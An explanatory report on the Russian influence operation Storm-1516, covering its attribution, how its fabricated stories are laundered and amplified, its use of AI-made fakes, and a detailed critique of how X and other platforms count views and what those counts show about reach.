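# How far Storm-1516's fake stories reach on X and other platforms, and what influence they have

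## What is Storm-1516, and what did Bloomberg report in April 2026?

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation that has produced fabricated news stories since August 2023 and spread them mainly on X. A typical story is a short video in which a supposed whistleblower, witness or reporter accuses a politician of theft, a sexual offence or election fraud. Many stories are about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife, Olena Zelenska, and others are about politicians in the United States, Germany, France, Hungary and Armenia. Each story counts as one claim, though it may appear in thousands of posts. When researchers write of an "operation" or a "campaign" by Storm-1516, they often mean one claim and its distribution.

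Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which studies online disinformation, first identified the operation in December 2023, according to *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), the Italian fact-checker Facta's account of a French government report. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center then named it Storm-1516. Microsoft renamed it "Neva Flood" in March 2025, but most researchers kept the older name.

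Storm-1516 is still active. In August 2026, X accounts with earlier ties to the operation spread four falsehoods about the Baltic states, according to *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Just before the US midterm elections, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported fakes targeting three Democratic Senate candidates.

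### Who runs it

The evidence is strongest for John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Russia in 2016. Clemson researchers found that DC Weekly, a fake news site, ran from Moscow on an internet address belonging to him. Dougan denied any affiliation with the site when a reporter asked him about it for NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*. VIGINUM, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, has since tied him to more than 290 fake news sites, a network researchers call CopyCop. It holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the sites, but says only that he may also help invent the claims.

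Sources differ in how sure they are about who directs Dougan. Catherine Belton reported in the Washington Post in October 2024 that he was working directly with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, citing Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service (excerpted in Dissent, 2024, as *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*). According to the documents, Yury Khoroshenky, also known as Khoroshevsky, financed and coordinated the operation and is an officer of GRU Unit 29155, which investigators have linked to sabotage and assassination attempts. Publicly, he was deputy director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank co-founded by the ultranationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin and run by Valery Korovin. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center at the end of 2024 for directing and subsidising deepfakes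 about candidates in that year's American election. VIGINUM found close links between the three men but calls Khoroshenky only "a potential officer" of the unit, and could not confirm that he or the unit is directly involved.

A leak in November 2026 filled part of that gap. Hackers published chats, emails and files from Dougan's devices after two newsrooms had examined them. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, an article for the German outlet CORRECTIV, concludes that the Center financed Dougan's activity. In 2022 and 2023 Khoroshevsky regularly sent him proof of payment for running his fake websites. Hock still relies on earlier press reports for Khoroshevsky's membership of Unit 29155. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, an article for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, states that membership as fact. Lyndell also describes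 how Khoroshevsky asked Dougan in May 2022 to post two links promoting a conspiracy theory about American laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, which Dougan did at once.

*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that CORRECTIV's reporters checked samples of the leaked files against other data, and that one person whose email appears in the leak confirmed having sent it. The anonymous source told the reporters that the set was incomplete. Receipts for websites are good evidence of who kept the sites running, but weaker evidence of who orders or writes a given claim.

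Storm-1516 also has roots in the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary leader whose Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg became known as the "troll factory". He died in August 2023, the month Storm-1516 appeared. Microsoft describes the operation as a likely offshoot of the agency. VIGINUM cannot confirm every link, but it found that influencers from organisations Prigozhin founded promote nearly all of the operation's claims, and that at least 17 of the foreign news outlets Storm-1516 uses had earlier published material for his network.

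Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Russia's Presidential Administration, directs the country's information war against the West, according to *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation by the independent Russian news site Meduza. Gnidaproject, a newsletter that follows the operation, interprets leaked papers from a Russian influence contractor the same way, and more tentatively as a sign that the Administration and the GRU coordinate, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*. Outsiders can check technical evidence of Dougan's part, but for evidence that the GRU is in command, the public still depends largely on governments and on files that intelligence services chose to pass on.

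### How a claim travels

VIGINUM divides the distribution of Storm-1516's stories into first publication, laundering, amplification and opportunistic repetition. An early fake story about Zelenska went through the first three stages in the typical way.

In a video posted on Instagram in late September 2023, a young woman said she used to work at the Cartier shop in New York and alleged that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there on jewellery. Fact-checkers found that the woman lived in Russia and had never worked for Cartier. Zelenska was in Canada on the day of the supposed purchase, according to a published summary of Holder and Baker's Bloomberg podcast episode *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026).

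The operators usually post such a video first from a throwaway account, which they open or buy for one claim and then abandon. VIGINUM found that 45 of the 77 claims it studied first appeared on throwaway accounts. Since March 2024 the operators have increasingly paid people with a following to post the claim first. The American X user AlphaFox78 admitted that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin Australian, had paid him $100 to post a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States. A smaller number of claims start on one of Dougan's sites.

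Laundering gives the claim a respectable-looking origin. The Cartier story next appeared in Nigeria as paid content, so anyone repeating it could cite a foreign publication instead of an unknown Instagram user. VIGINUM confirmed this step for at least half of the 77 claims, mostly through outlets in Africa and the Middle East. The prices are low. For example, the news site The South African acknowledged receiving about 620 euros from an intermediary for an article on 1.9 million Kenyan workers supposedly about to move to Germany.

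The next step is amplification, in which paid, controlled or allied accounts and sites spread the claim. DC Weekly ran the Cartier story, and Dougan's sites do the same for nearly every claim. They retell it, cite the laundering outlet as the source and embed the video. Pro-Russian influencers then share the claim in several languages, as do X accounts that mostly repost. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns and found that the busiest account took part in 26 of them. That account averaged more than 325 posts a day, and reposts made up 93.9 percent of what it published in 2026.

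The sequence can be quick. A fake story about Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, appeared on a throwaway YouTube account on 29 July 2024 and on a Nigerian news site the next day. The amplifying accounts began posting it on 31 July.

In the last stage, other people repeat the claim for their own reasons. VIGINUM includes Russian embassies, state media and sympathetic Western commentators in this stage. It thinks most of them act without instructions, but does not rule out that the operators prompt some. The stage also includes breakout, when a claim is repeated by people or media outside the accounts that the operators set up, pay or count as allies. The best-known case is a November 2023 claim that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member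 of the House, both repeated it.

### What AI does and what people still do

According to NewsGuard research described in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025), the operators' first videos, posted in late 2023, showed real people posing as whistleblowers, and by early 2024 they had moved to AI-generated personas and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a person). AI therefore supplies faces and voices when a story is first published. A supposed whistleblower no longer has to hide behind a mask or a blurred picture, and the operators can impersonate real people. During the 2024 American campaign, they circulated synthetic audio in which Barack Obama seemed to blame his own party for the attempt on Donald Trump's life. In Germany, they faked a video in which a former adviser to the member of parliament Marcus Faber appeared to say that Faber was a Russian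 agent.

To amplify the fakes, the operators mainly need text. They use generative AI to rewrite ordinary press articles and fill the CopyCop sites, so that a fake sits among hundreds of plausible items. The leaked files include a reconstruction of a program that Dougan developed himself to spread such articles in bulk. Bernhard calls this program the heart of the campaign. The finished pages also show traces of automation. On sites aimed at Armenia, DFRLab's researchers found Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian, including some Russian stems with correct Armenian endings. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that an automated pipeline produced the text from Russian.

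AI may also be used for the posts on X. OpenAI published a report on a content farm with ties to Rybar, a Russian pro-war channel. *Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, notes that one group of the farm's material leads to accounts in Storm-1516's distribution network. Ukrainian intelligence says that Unit 29155 bought the servers and the AI tools. That fits the documents behind the Washington Post's report, according to which the GRU helped one of the operators obtain such tools.

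People still do much of the work. Facta relays VIGINUM's estimate that the operators recruited people for more than half of the 77 claims, to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or take part in a staged scene. One French-speaking man appears in three of them, filmed twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel. Most of these performers just read out a text, often with an Eastern European accent that does not suit the role. The operators also forge documents. In July 2024 they claimed that Zelenska had bought a Bugatti for 4.5 million euros. Their video had visible AI flaws, and the invoice they added to back it up contained a spelling mistake. Bugatti confirmed that the invoice was false. Laundering depends least on AI, since the operators pay an existing outlet for the use of its name. AI has plainly made the video and filler text cheaper to produce, but to reach an audience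 the operators still need money or an ally who already has one.

### What Bloomberg counted

In an investigation published in late April 2026, Bloomberg called Storm-1516 the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war, as quoted in The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026). The figures below come from Meduza's summary. Bloomberg identified more than 190 fabricated stories that had appeared online since August 2023. More than 40 percent were aimed at Ukraine, and another third at elections in other countries. In the first quarter of 2026 the operators produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier, and in late March and early April a new one came out almost every day. Several dozen concerned Hungary, which was about to vote, and more than 25 concerned Armenia, where an election was due in June.

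An older count provides a partial check on this. When the French Foreign Ministry published *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) in May, the official figure was VIGINUM's 77 claims, 35 of which (45 percent) targeted Ukraine. That share is close to the one in the newer count. If both counts used the same rules, the operators produced about four claims a month up to March 2025 and about eight a month afterwards, which is consistent with the doubling Bloomberg found.

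They probably did not follow quite the same rules. The totals depend heavily on what a compiler counts as a separate story and how much evidence they require before attributing it to Storm-1516. NewsGuard, a company that tracks provably false claims, attributed only 24 false claims to Storm-1516 in 2025, while DFRLab compiled 45 campaigns against Armenia alone between June 2025 and June 2026. The upward trend seems more reliable than any single total, but no one can tell from these counts how much of the rise is due to AI and how much to a larger budget or a busier electoral calendar.

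Bloomberg found that a single X account, Johnny Midnight, published almost 60 of the stories, close to a third of the total, to more than 630,000 followers. Since February 2024 the account has had a paid blue checkmark, which makes its posts more visible. Nobody has publicly identified its owner. X suspended the account after Bloomberg's enquiry and restored it a week later. Gnidaproject lists it among the accounts that the material in OpenAI's report leads to. The evidence shows that Johnny Midnight is an important distributor, but not that its owner makes the videos, takes orders from Moscow or receives money.

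Bloomberg's figure of 190 measures production, which is not enough to establish influence. The easiest number to find is views, which count how many times a platform displayed a post. According to VIGINUM, an October 2024 video that falsely accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice president, of sexual assault drew more than five million views on X in less than 24 hours. One person can generate several views and scroll past every time, so the number of people reached is usually lower. Those people may dismiss the claim, or may already have believed something similar for years. Showing that the claim changed beliefs requires finding a difference between people who saw it and comparable people who did not. Even then, a changed belief may never affect what someone does. Vance voted against an aid package for Ukraine on 6 December 2023, about two weeks after the yacht claim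 appeared, and he mentioned the yachts when explaining why he opposed further support. Whether the claim changed his vote depends on how he would have voted without it.

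## What does a count of 2.9 million views on one X post show?

An X post from March 2026 that falsely tied Zelensky to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein got 2.9 million views. The figure comes second-hand from a news aggregator, and its exact origin is unclear. Meduza lists the Epstein story among the fakes about Zelensky that news organisations have debunked, but gives no view count or account name. Without a link to the post or a saved copy, outsiders cannot establish who published it, on which day, or how long it had been online when someone recorded the view count.

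The post with 2.9 million views probably carried a story about a supposed casting agency called Centrocast. According to gnidaproject, the operators launched a video "investigation" around 6 March 2026 alleging that the agency had worked with Kvartal 95, the studio Zelensky co-founded as a comedian, and had trafficked Ukrainian minors for Epstein. Posts about the video linked to a new website named "Epstein Files Database". The subject and month match those of the post, but gnidaproject lists stories and gives no figures for single posts, so the identification is an inference.

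Epstein was a convenient subject because the US Department of Justice had recently released a large body of records about him, and few people would search them before sharing a claim. Between early February and late March the operators also used his name against Macron, against Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, and against Ágnes Forsthoffer, a vice-president of the Hungarian opposition party Tisza.

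Fact-checkers have rejected several versions of the accusation against Zelensky. Payne (2026), in *TASS Report FALSELY Claims Zelensky Is Child Trafficker In Epstein Files*, examined an X post of 18 April that called Zelensky a listed child trafficker. His name appears in 39 documents on the Justice Department's website, but none concerns child trafficking. Thomas (2026), in the Euronews article *Fake footage allegedly shows Zelenskyy's friendship with Jeffrey Epstein*, examined AI-made images and found no credible evidence that Zelensky and Epstein had ever met. According to Veridica's *FAKE NEWS*, Russian state media also carried the trafficking accusation, which then surfaced in Romania. Some people who saw the March post may therefore have seen the accusation elsewhere.

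### What X counts

According to X's *About view counts*, anyone logged in to X who views a post adds to its count, whether they see it in the home feed, in search results or on a profile, and whether or not they follow the author. Authors' views of their own posts count too. Repeat views also count, so a person who sees a post on the web and then on a phone adds two. X defines the figure in its developer documentation as the number of times a post "appeared on a user's screen". Neither definition requires a minimum viewing time or a click.

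X also counts only views by logged-in users and excludes views of a post embedded in another website, such as a news article. The 2.9 million does not include views of the Epstein post as a screenshot or as a copy on Telegram either.

X counts video views separately and more strictly. According to X's *Media Studio Analytics*, a video view requires at least two seconds of watching with at least half of the player in view. One of the fakes about Hungary in March 2026 was an eleven-minute video, so watching just 0.3 percent of it could count as a view.

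The 2.9 million is almost certainly a count of post views, which X shows to every reader next to the post's date and time. X adds up video views across all posts that contain the same video, so a video total would not describe a single post. But people with access to X's data interface can retrieve that total, and a careless writer could have attached it to one post. In that case, the number would be better evidence that people watched the video, but it would overstate how widely this post was distributed.

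X collects much of the information that would show how many people saw the fake and where they live. Account owners with access to its video analytics can look up their viewers' countries, the average watch time and the share of plays that ran to the end. Through the data interface, they can also see how many different users played each part of a video and how many views came from paid promotion. X gives owners these figures only for their own posts, and the interface provides them only for 30 days after publication. For a post from early March, that period ended in early April, weeks before Bloomberg published its investigation.

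### How other platforms count

Storm-1516's stories often spread from one platform to another, and a view does not mean the same thing on every platform. Most posts about the Durov fake, for example, linked to a video on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical clips. Someone who saw such a post on X and opened the link added one view on each platform.

YouTube has relaxed its definition of a view twice. Since 31 March 2025 it has counted a view each time a Short starts to play or replay. On 24 August 2026 it applied the same rule to all formats, so a view now counts from the first frame, even if the video starts automatically on the home page (YouTube, 2026). YouTube keeps the older measure as the "engaged view", which requires a person to click on the video or watch past the first seconds. The 2026 change applies only to new views, so the total for a longer video from March 2026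 may now combine the two measures. The trade publication Tubefilter (2025) attributed the 2025 change to competition for advertisers, who compare Shorts with vertical video on rival platforms.

TikTok has explained its method less fully than its rivals. *What is considered a view for each platform*, a help page from the analytics vendor Winnin, relies on a sentence in TikTok's advice to advertisers that defines a view as the start of a video and excludes replays. Since November 2024, Facebook has used one measure for all types of content, which Meta introduced in *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024). Meta's developer documentation sets the threshold for a play of a reel, Facebook's short video format, at one millisecond.

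| Platform | What adds a view | Minimum time | Do repeats count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, posts | The post appears on a logged-in user's screen | None stated | Yes |
| X, videos | A logged-in user watches with at least half the player in view | 2 seconds | Not stated |
| YouTube, since 24 August 2026 | The first frame plays, including by autoplay | None | Yes for Shorts |
| TikTok | The video starts to play | None | Replays do not, but a later showing does |
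| Facebook | A video plays, or a photo or text post is on screen | 1 millisecond for reels | Yes |

A text post on X and a video on TikTok can thus have equal counts even though the post only appeared on screens while the video at least began to play. The platforms also differ in what they disclose about false views. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, the company tries to count people, not computer programs, and may discard "low-quality playbacks", such as those from a person who uses several devices to watch the same video. X gives nearly the same situation as an example of two valid views, and its help page describes no filter for automated views. X may remove some anyway, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

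Meta comes closest to publishing the number that matters for influence, because its *Widely Viewed Content Report* gives viewers separately from views. The report covers the most popular public content on Facebook. If one person sees the same item every morning for a week, Meta counts seven views and one viewer. X doesn't show the public how many viewers a post had.

### Why 2.9 million views are not 2.9 million persuaded people

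Repeat views are likely for a Storm-1516 story because dozens of allied accounts repost the same material. Someone who follows several of them can see one post many times in a few days, and each appearance adds a view. The people who see a post most often are also likely to be those who chose to follow such accounts, and they may need the least persuading.

The operation uses bot accounts to amplify its claims, according to the NewsGuard analysis *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026). A bot that loads the post while logged in to X may add views that don't come from a human. A bot that only sends a repost doesn't have to display the post, so by X's definition it adds no view, but its repost can still put the fake in front of real people. A large number of bots among the reposting accounts therefore doesn't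 prove that most of the views came from bots, and no study has published the human share of views for the March post.

X sells paying accounts, including Johnny Midnight, a better position in the feed. The resulting views are real, because the fake did appear on people's screens. But those people did not necessarily look for it, so the number of views is poor evidence of public demand for the story. X also includes views from advertising in the count, because promoted posts show their views like any others. It is unknown whether the March post came from a paying account or had any advertising behind it.

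Many people scroll past, and a post can count as viewed while they are looking at the one above it. A fake video needs more attention than most posts because the accusation usually takes a minute or more to unfold. Someone who saw only the caption may still remember "something about Zelensky and Epstein", so even a brief view is sometimes useful to the operators. The count includes both that person and people who noticed nothing, with no way to tell them apart.

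Other viewers come because they already doubt the story. Journalists, researchers and government staff open such posts to examine them, and their readers follow. When the French foreign ministry's X account rebutted the fake about Macron and Epstein, everyone who then looked at the original added to its view count. View counts also include hostile readers. Gnidaproject describes a series of articles published under the name of Istvan Toth, probably an invented Hungarian journalist. Storm-1516's distribution network promoted one of the articles. The series drew mostly negative responses, and one reader looked forward to the defeat of the "Goulash-Putin", meaning Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister.

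Finally, the viewers may live in countries that have no part in the decision the operators want to influence. An English-language post about Zelensky can reach people in the United States, India, Nigeria and Australia. If the aim is to weaken support for Ukraine in the US Congress, a view in Nigeria contributes little. The audience of a German-language post is more likely to live mostly in one region, but the public view count still isn't broken down by country.

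### From views to people: a worked example

A simple formula turns a view count into a rough number of people in one country:

People reached in a target country = V × h ÷ f × s

V is the number of views (2.9 million for the March post), h is the share of views that came from humans, f is the average number of views per person, and s is the share of those people who were in the target country. Nobody has published h, f or s, so the values below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

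| Assumptions | h | f | s | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 232,000 |
| Low | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 14,500 |
| High | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | About 1.2 million |

In the middle case, 80 percent of the 2.9 million views are human, which makes 2.32 million. At two views per person, these came from 1.16 million people, and a fifth of those is 232,000. That would be roughly one person in 1,500 in the United States, or one in 300 in France.

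The highest result is about 83 times the lowest. The share of people in the target country accounts for a factor of ten, views per person for a factor of about four, and the human share for a factor of only two. Under these assumptions, knowing where the viewers were would help more than knowing how many views came from bots. If the account owner's analytics showed that 40 percent of viewers were in the United States, for example, s would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the middle result would double to 464,000.

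The formula assumes that people in the target country saw the post as often as people elsewhere. It also counts everyone who had the post on a screen as reached, including those who scrolled past. If the post was a video and a quarter of the 232,000 stayed for the two seconds that X requires for a video view, 58,000 people saw at least the beginning. Finding out how many of them believed it, or changed their minds because of it, requires other kinds of evidence.

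Many people may have encountered a claim even if one post about it has a low view count, because the same story may appear in thousands of other posts, on other platforms and in private messages. A researcher would have to know how much the audiences overlap to add them together.

### When views become "viewers"

The NewsGuard analysis by Huet and colleagues makes the common mistake of treating views as viewers. Its subtitle says 30 fakes about France and Germany reached "hundreds of millions of viewers", while the text reports 274 million views on X for 34 false claims since January 2025. The difference between 30 and 34 is harmless, since four of the claims date from 2026. But one person can account for many views, so 274 million views doesn't mean 274 million viewers.

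Hundreds of millions of viewers would be more people than live in France and Germany, which together have about 150 million inhabitants. The 274 million views could come from far fewer people. Over 14 months, someone who follows a few of the accounts that spread these stories could easily have 20 of the posts on screen. If every viewer had seen that many, the total would correspond to 13.7 million people, who might live anywhere. Twenty is only an illustration, but there were fewer viewers than views if anyone saw more than one of the posts or saw one twice.

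The body of the analysis uses "views" correctly, and the slip in the subtitle may just be an attempt to make it livelier. But other writers are most likely to repeat the subtitle. X also blurs the distinction between views and viewers. On its help page, the company answers the question "Who counts as a viewer?" by explaining what counts as a view, and it tells users that the counts let them see the "reach" of their posts.

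### What the number is good for

The count does show that X displayed the post very widely, almost certainly to people beyond its author's followers. If Johnny Midnight had published the story, and only its 630,000 or so followers had seen it, each would have had to see it four to five times on average. Such a post must usually have reached other people through reposts, X's recommendations or both. Reaching them is not enough to count as breakout, because the accounts that reposted it may all have belonged to the operation or its allies.

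A post with 2.9 million views is also exceptional among those that spread such fakes. The story about Macron and Epstein drew 20.4 million views across 38,000 X posts, according to Huet and colleagues, an average of about 540 per post. A few large posts can therefore account for more views than thousands of small ones. In December 2025 the operators circulated a video claiming that Ukrainian investigators had found $14 million in cash and foreign passports for Zelensky in his former chief of staff's office. Euromaidan Press reported that the video had 4 million views across 4,300 posts and that a single post reached 1.8 million in one day. If the total includes that post, it accounts for nearly half of the views.

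The fairest comparison is with other posts on X. A fake story about the Moldovan president, Maia Sandu, had at least 2.3 million views in one post, according to The Ukrainian Week. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* gives about 2 million for a post by Jim Ferguson, a former parliamentary candidate for Britain's Brexit Party, which claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in the Burj Khalifa. The March post has somewhat more views than either. Reporters tend to note a count because it is large, so these posts are examples of Storm-1516's successes, and readers can infer little from them about how its average story does. The age of the posts also matters, because a count can keep growing for months.

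A fake can also reach a similar view count without Storm-1516's elaborate preparation. On 20 June 2026 an X user passed on a rumour that a Russian airstrike had killed Zelensky. The German broadcaster DW found that the post had 2.7 million views, and that the explosion people shared as evidence had nothing to do with Ukraine.

Promotion by the same network can also fail. REST Media, an anonymous portal that Storm-1516's distribution accounts promoted for a long time, announced its closure in March 2026. Gnidaproject reports that most of the portal's articles had received fewer than a thousand views. These figures are not directly comparable with views on X, because opening an article takes more effort than glancing at a post. But the operators were evidently much better at getting posts seen than at getting people to open articles.

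## How are totals of hundreds of millions of views compiled?

X shows a view count on each post but publishes no total for a fake story that appears in thousands of posts. Researchers and fact-checking companies compile these totals by deciding which stories come from Storm-1516, searching for posts that carry each story, and adding up the views. Every step requires judgement, so two careful teams can arrive at very different totals.

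### Which stories belong to the operation

Storm-1516's operators don't sign their work, so researchers infer authorship from the operation's habits. DFRLab attributed four falsehoods about the Baltic states to Storm-1516 partly because X accounts with a record of spreading its stories had started or helped spread them between 30 July and 17 August 2026. The accounts had also cloned the websites and logos of well-known media, as the operation often does. Together, these signs make a reasonable case. The accounts' record alone would be weaker evidence, because an account that regularly spreads Storm-1516's stories can also pick up a rumour that someone else invented. Anyone who relied only on that record would then add the rumour and all its views to the operation's total.

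Websites can provide firmer evidence. In its Armenian study, DFRLab examined 18 Armenian-language sites that the research group CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. All 18 gave their images short random names drawn from the same unusual set of letters and digits, while none of 43 other Armenian news sites did. A single publishing tool probably supplied all 18, but DFRLab notes that such evidence alone does not show who ran them.

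Other attributions depend on sources whom outsiders cannot question. *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, a NewsGuard analysis by Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe, cites an unnamed European security source who confirmed that five fake stories about France came from Storm-1516.

Stories that first appear in real news outlets are harder to classify. More than half of the stories about Armenia that DFRLab analysed first appeared in established Turkish media, and the X accounts then promoted them as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no meaningful technical links between the Turkish outlets and did not establish that they knowingly take part. Anyone compiling a total has to decide whether the operators planted such a story or picked it up because it was useful, and whether to count the outlet's own readers.

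A list by gnidaproject of fakes from April and May 2026 shows how much such decisions matter. It has 32 entries for Storm-1516, four of which gnidaproject also ties to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group linked to Prigozhin. Another five "investigations" by the foundation appear under a separate heading. From the same list, a compiler could count 28 Storm-1516 stories by leaving out everything tied to the foundation, or 37 by including all of it.

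### Which posts count

Once compilers have chosen a story, they look for posts that link to it, contain its video or use its distinctive names and phrases. The search also finds posts by people who mock the story and fact-checkers who refute it, and a rebuttal from a large account can get more views than most posts that support the fake. To remove rebuttals, someone has to read the posts or rely on software to sort them.

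NewsGuard writes that posts and articles "advanced" the claims, which suggests that its analysts left rebuttals out, but it does not explain how in its published analyses. One of its totals covers 175,000 items, too many for a small team to read closely.

The compiler must also decide what to do with ordinary users who repeat a story in good faith. Their posts belong in a total that describes how far the story spread, but not in one that describes what the operators' own accounts achieved. DFRLab looked for signs of coordination by comparing the wording of posts. Its script gives each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, a weight:

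Weight = frequency in the post × log(all posts ÷ posts that contain the word or pair)

Rarer words get more weight, and a word that appears in every post gets a weight of zero because the logarithm of one is zero. The script uses these weights to score how similar two posts are, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical). DFRLab treated scores above 0.75 as a signal of coordinated posting from a template. It also warned that reporters covering the same event naturally use the same names and places. Machine translation, which DFRLab used for 56 of 529 messages, can also raise scores by making different phrasings more alike. A high score is a reason to look more closely at two accounts, but it doesn't prove that they work together.

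Including reposts can greatly inflate the number of posts without changing the views much, because a plain repost on X has no view counter of its own and people who see it add to the original's count. If the software copies the original's count onto every repost, however, the total includes the same views more than once. DFRLab avoided both problems by collecting only original posts. NewsGuard does not state whether it included reposts.

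Deleted posts usually reduce a total, because a search finds only what is still online. They can be counted only if someone saved them and their view counts earlier. When X suspended Johnny Midnight for a week, a total compiled from live posts during that time would have left out the account, which had published almost 60 of Bloomberg's 190 or so stories.

NewsGuard's count for the five French stories adds up views from a dozen platforms, including Reddit, Facebook and Rumble, which define views in different ways. A total for X alone is more consistent but leaves out more people. According to gnidaproject, the operators used English-language fake sites and X to reach a global audience during the Hungarian campaign, and Facebook advertisements in Hungarian to reach local people. They later used a similar method in Armenia. An advertised story there claiming that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan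 had groped Macron at a concert received close to 500 comments on Facebook. In both countries, a total for X would leave out much of the audience that could vote.

The totals also include any fake views. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts before the American midterm elections, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The posts included AI-made clips of actors and musicians attacking Democrats. Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) identifies the operation as Matryoshka, a separate Russian campaign known for videos that imitate Western media. The report shows that view counts on X can be inflated, but it is not evidence that Storm-1516 buys views.

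### What NewsGuard's totals amount to

NewsGuard has published two large totals for Storm-1516's stories about western Europe. The earlier one covers five claims about France from December 2024 to March 2025, including that Zelensky had secretly bought a French bank for 1.2 billion euros and that Islamist militants had threatened to burn down Notre-Dame. The claims appeared in 38,877 posts and drew 55.8 million views. For the previous four months, NewsGuard had found only one Storm-1516 claim about France, with 938 posts and 845,000 views.

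The later analysis, by Huet and colleagues, covers the 34 claims about France and Germany that drew 274 million views on X. The claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles between January 2025 and February 2026. The two analyses overlap by three months, so adding their totals would count some views twice.

The table divides NewsGuard's totals by the number of claims or posts, which NewsGuard does not do. For comparison, it also includes NewsGuard's count for five claims in November 2025, as reported by Euromaidan Press, and DFRLab's count for a sample of 15 campaigns against Armenia.

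| Stories about | Source | Claims | Posts | Views | Views per claim | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, December 2024 to March 2025 | Huet and colleagues | 5 | 38,877 | 55.8 million | 11.2 million | 1,435 |
| France and Germany, first half of 2025 | Huet and colleagues | 12 | Not used | 97 million | 8.1 million | – |
| France and Germany, second half of 2025 | Huet and colleagues | 18 | Not used | 147 million | 8.2 million | – |
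| Various subjects, November 2025 | Euromaidan Press | 5 | 11,900, including articles | 43 million | 8.6 million | 3,613 |
| Armenia, 2025 to 2026 | DFRLab | 15 | 475 | 149.5 million | 10 million | 314,737 |

The table gives no views per post for the France and Germany claims because the 175,000 items include articles, while the 274 million views come from X alone.

An average post in DFRLab's sample of stories about Armenia had about 219 times as many views as one in NewsGuard's French set, but views per claim were similar, at 10 million for DFRLab and 11.2 million for NewsGuard. DFRLab found about 32 original posts per campaign, whereas NewsGuard found nearly 7,800 posts per claim, many of which may have had almost no audience. Posts with few views lower the average per post but barely change the total, so views per claim are the safer measure for comparing sets of stories.

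From the first half of 2025 to the second, the number of claims about France and Germany rose from 12 to 18, and their views rose from 97 million to 147 million. Views per claim stayed near 8 million, so the total grew because the operators released more stories. The four claims from early 2026 averaged 7.3 million views, despite having had less time to spread.

The average may have stayed steady because the same accounts showed each new story to much the same people. In that case, most of the additional 50 million views came from people who had already seen earlier fakes, and reach grew far less than total views. Alternatively, X's recommendations might have brought each story a new audience of about the same size. Public view counts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

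A story about France may also have few French viewers. In NewsGuard's earlier analysis, only 1,284 of the 38,877 posts (3.3 percent) came from accounts based in France. In DFRLab's Armenian sample, 91 percent of the posts were in English, and Armenian appeared in just two of the 15 campaigns. The first column of the table therefore shows only which countries the stories are about.

### Why an average post can be misleading

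On 26 November 2025, a website posing as the British newspaper the Daily Express published a fake story about the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. It claimed that he had severely injured an airport worker while piloting his private plane at Lydd airport in southern England in July 2024, and had promised the man money to keep quiet. In a video published with the story, a man who called himself James Okafor said he was the victim. The operators put the name of a real Daily Mail journalist on the article. An airport manager told NewsGuard that there had been no such accident and that no James Okafor had ever worked there.

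Posts repeating the claim received 7.8 million views within four days, across 1,410 posts on X and Telegram. That is an average of 5,532 views per post, but there may not have been a single post with roughly that many. NewsGuard has not published the views of each post. As a hypothetical example, if ten posts had 600,000 views each, the other 1,400 would have 1.8 million in total, or about 1,300 each on average, and many of those could have had fewer than a hundred.

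Such an uneven distribution is realistic, since the December 2025 video about cash for Zelensky apparently got nearly half its views from one post. If the Merz claim spread in a similar way, its audience depended mainly on who published the largest posts and who saw those accounts in their feeds. In that case, deleting ten large posts on the first day could have removed most of the total, even though deleting a thousand of the smallest would have made little difference.

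Averages per claim have the same weakness, though to a lesser degree. One of the five stories about France accounted for 14.6 million of the 55.8 million views. In it, a supposed AIDS activist claimed that his late brother had had an affair with Macron. The most viewed of the 15 Armenian campaigns, a story about handing over territory, had 24.13 million views.

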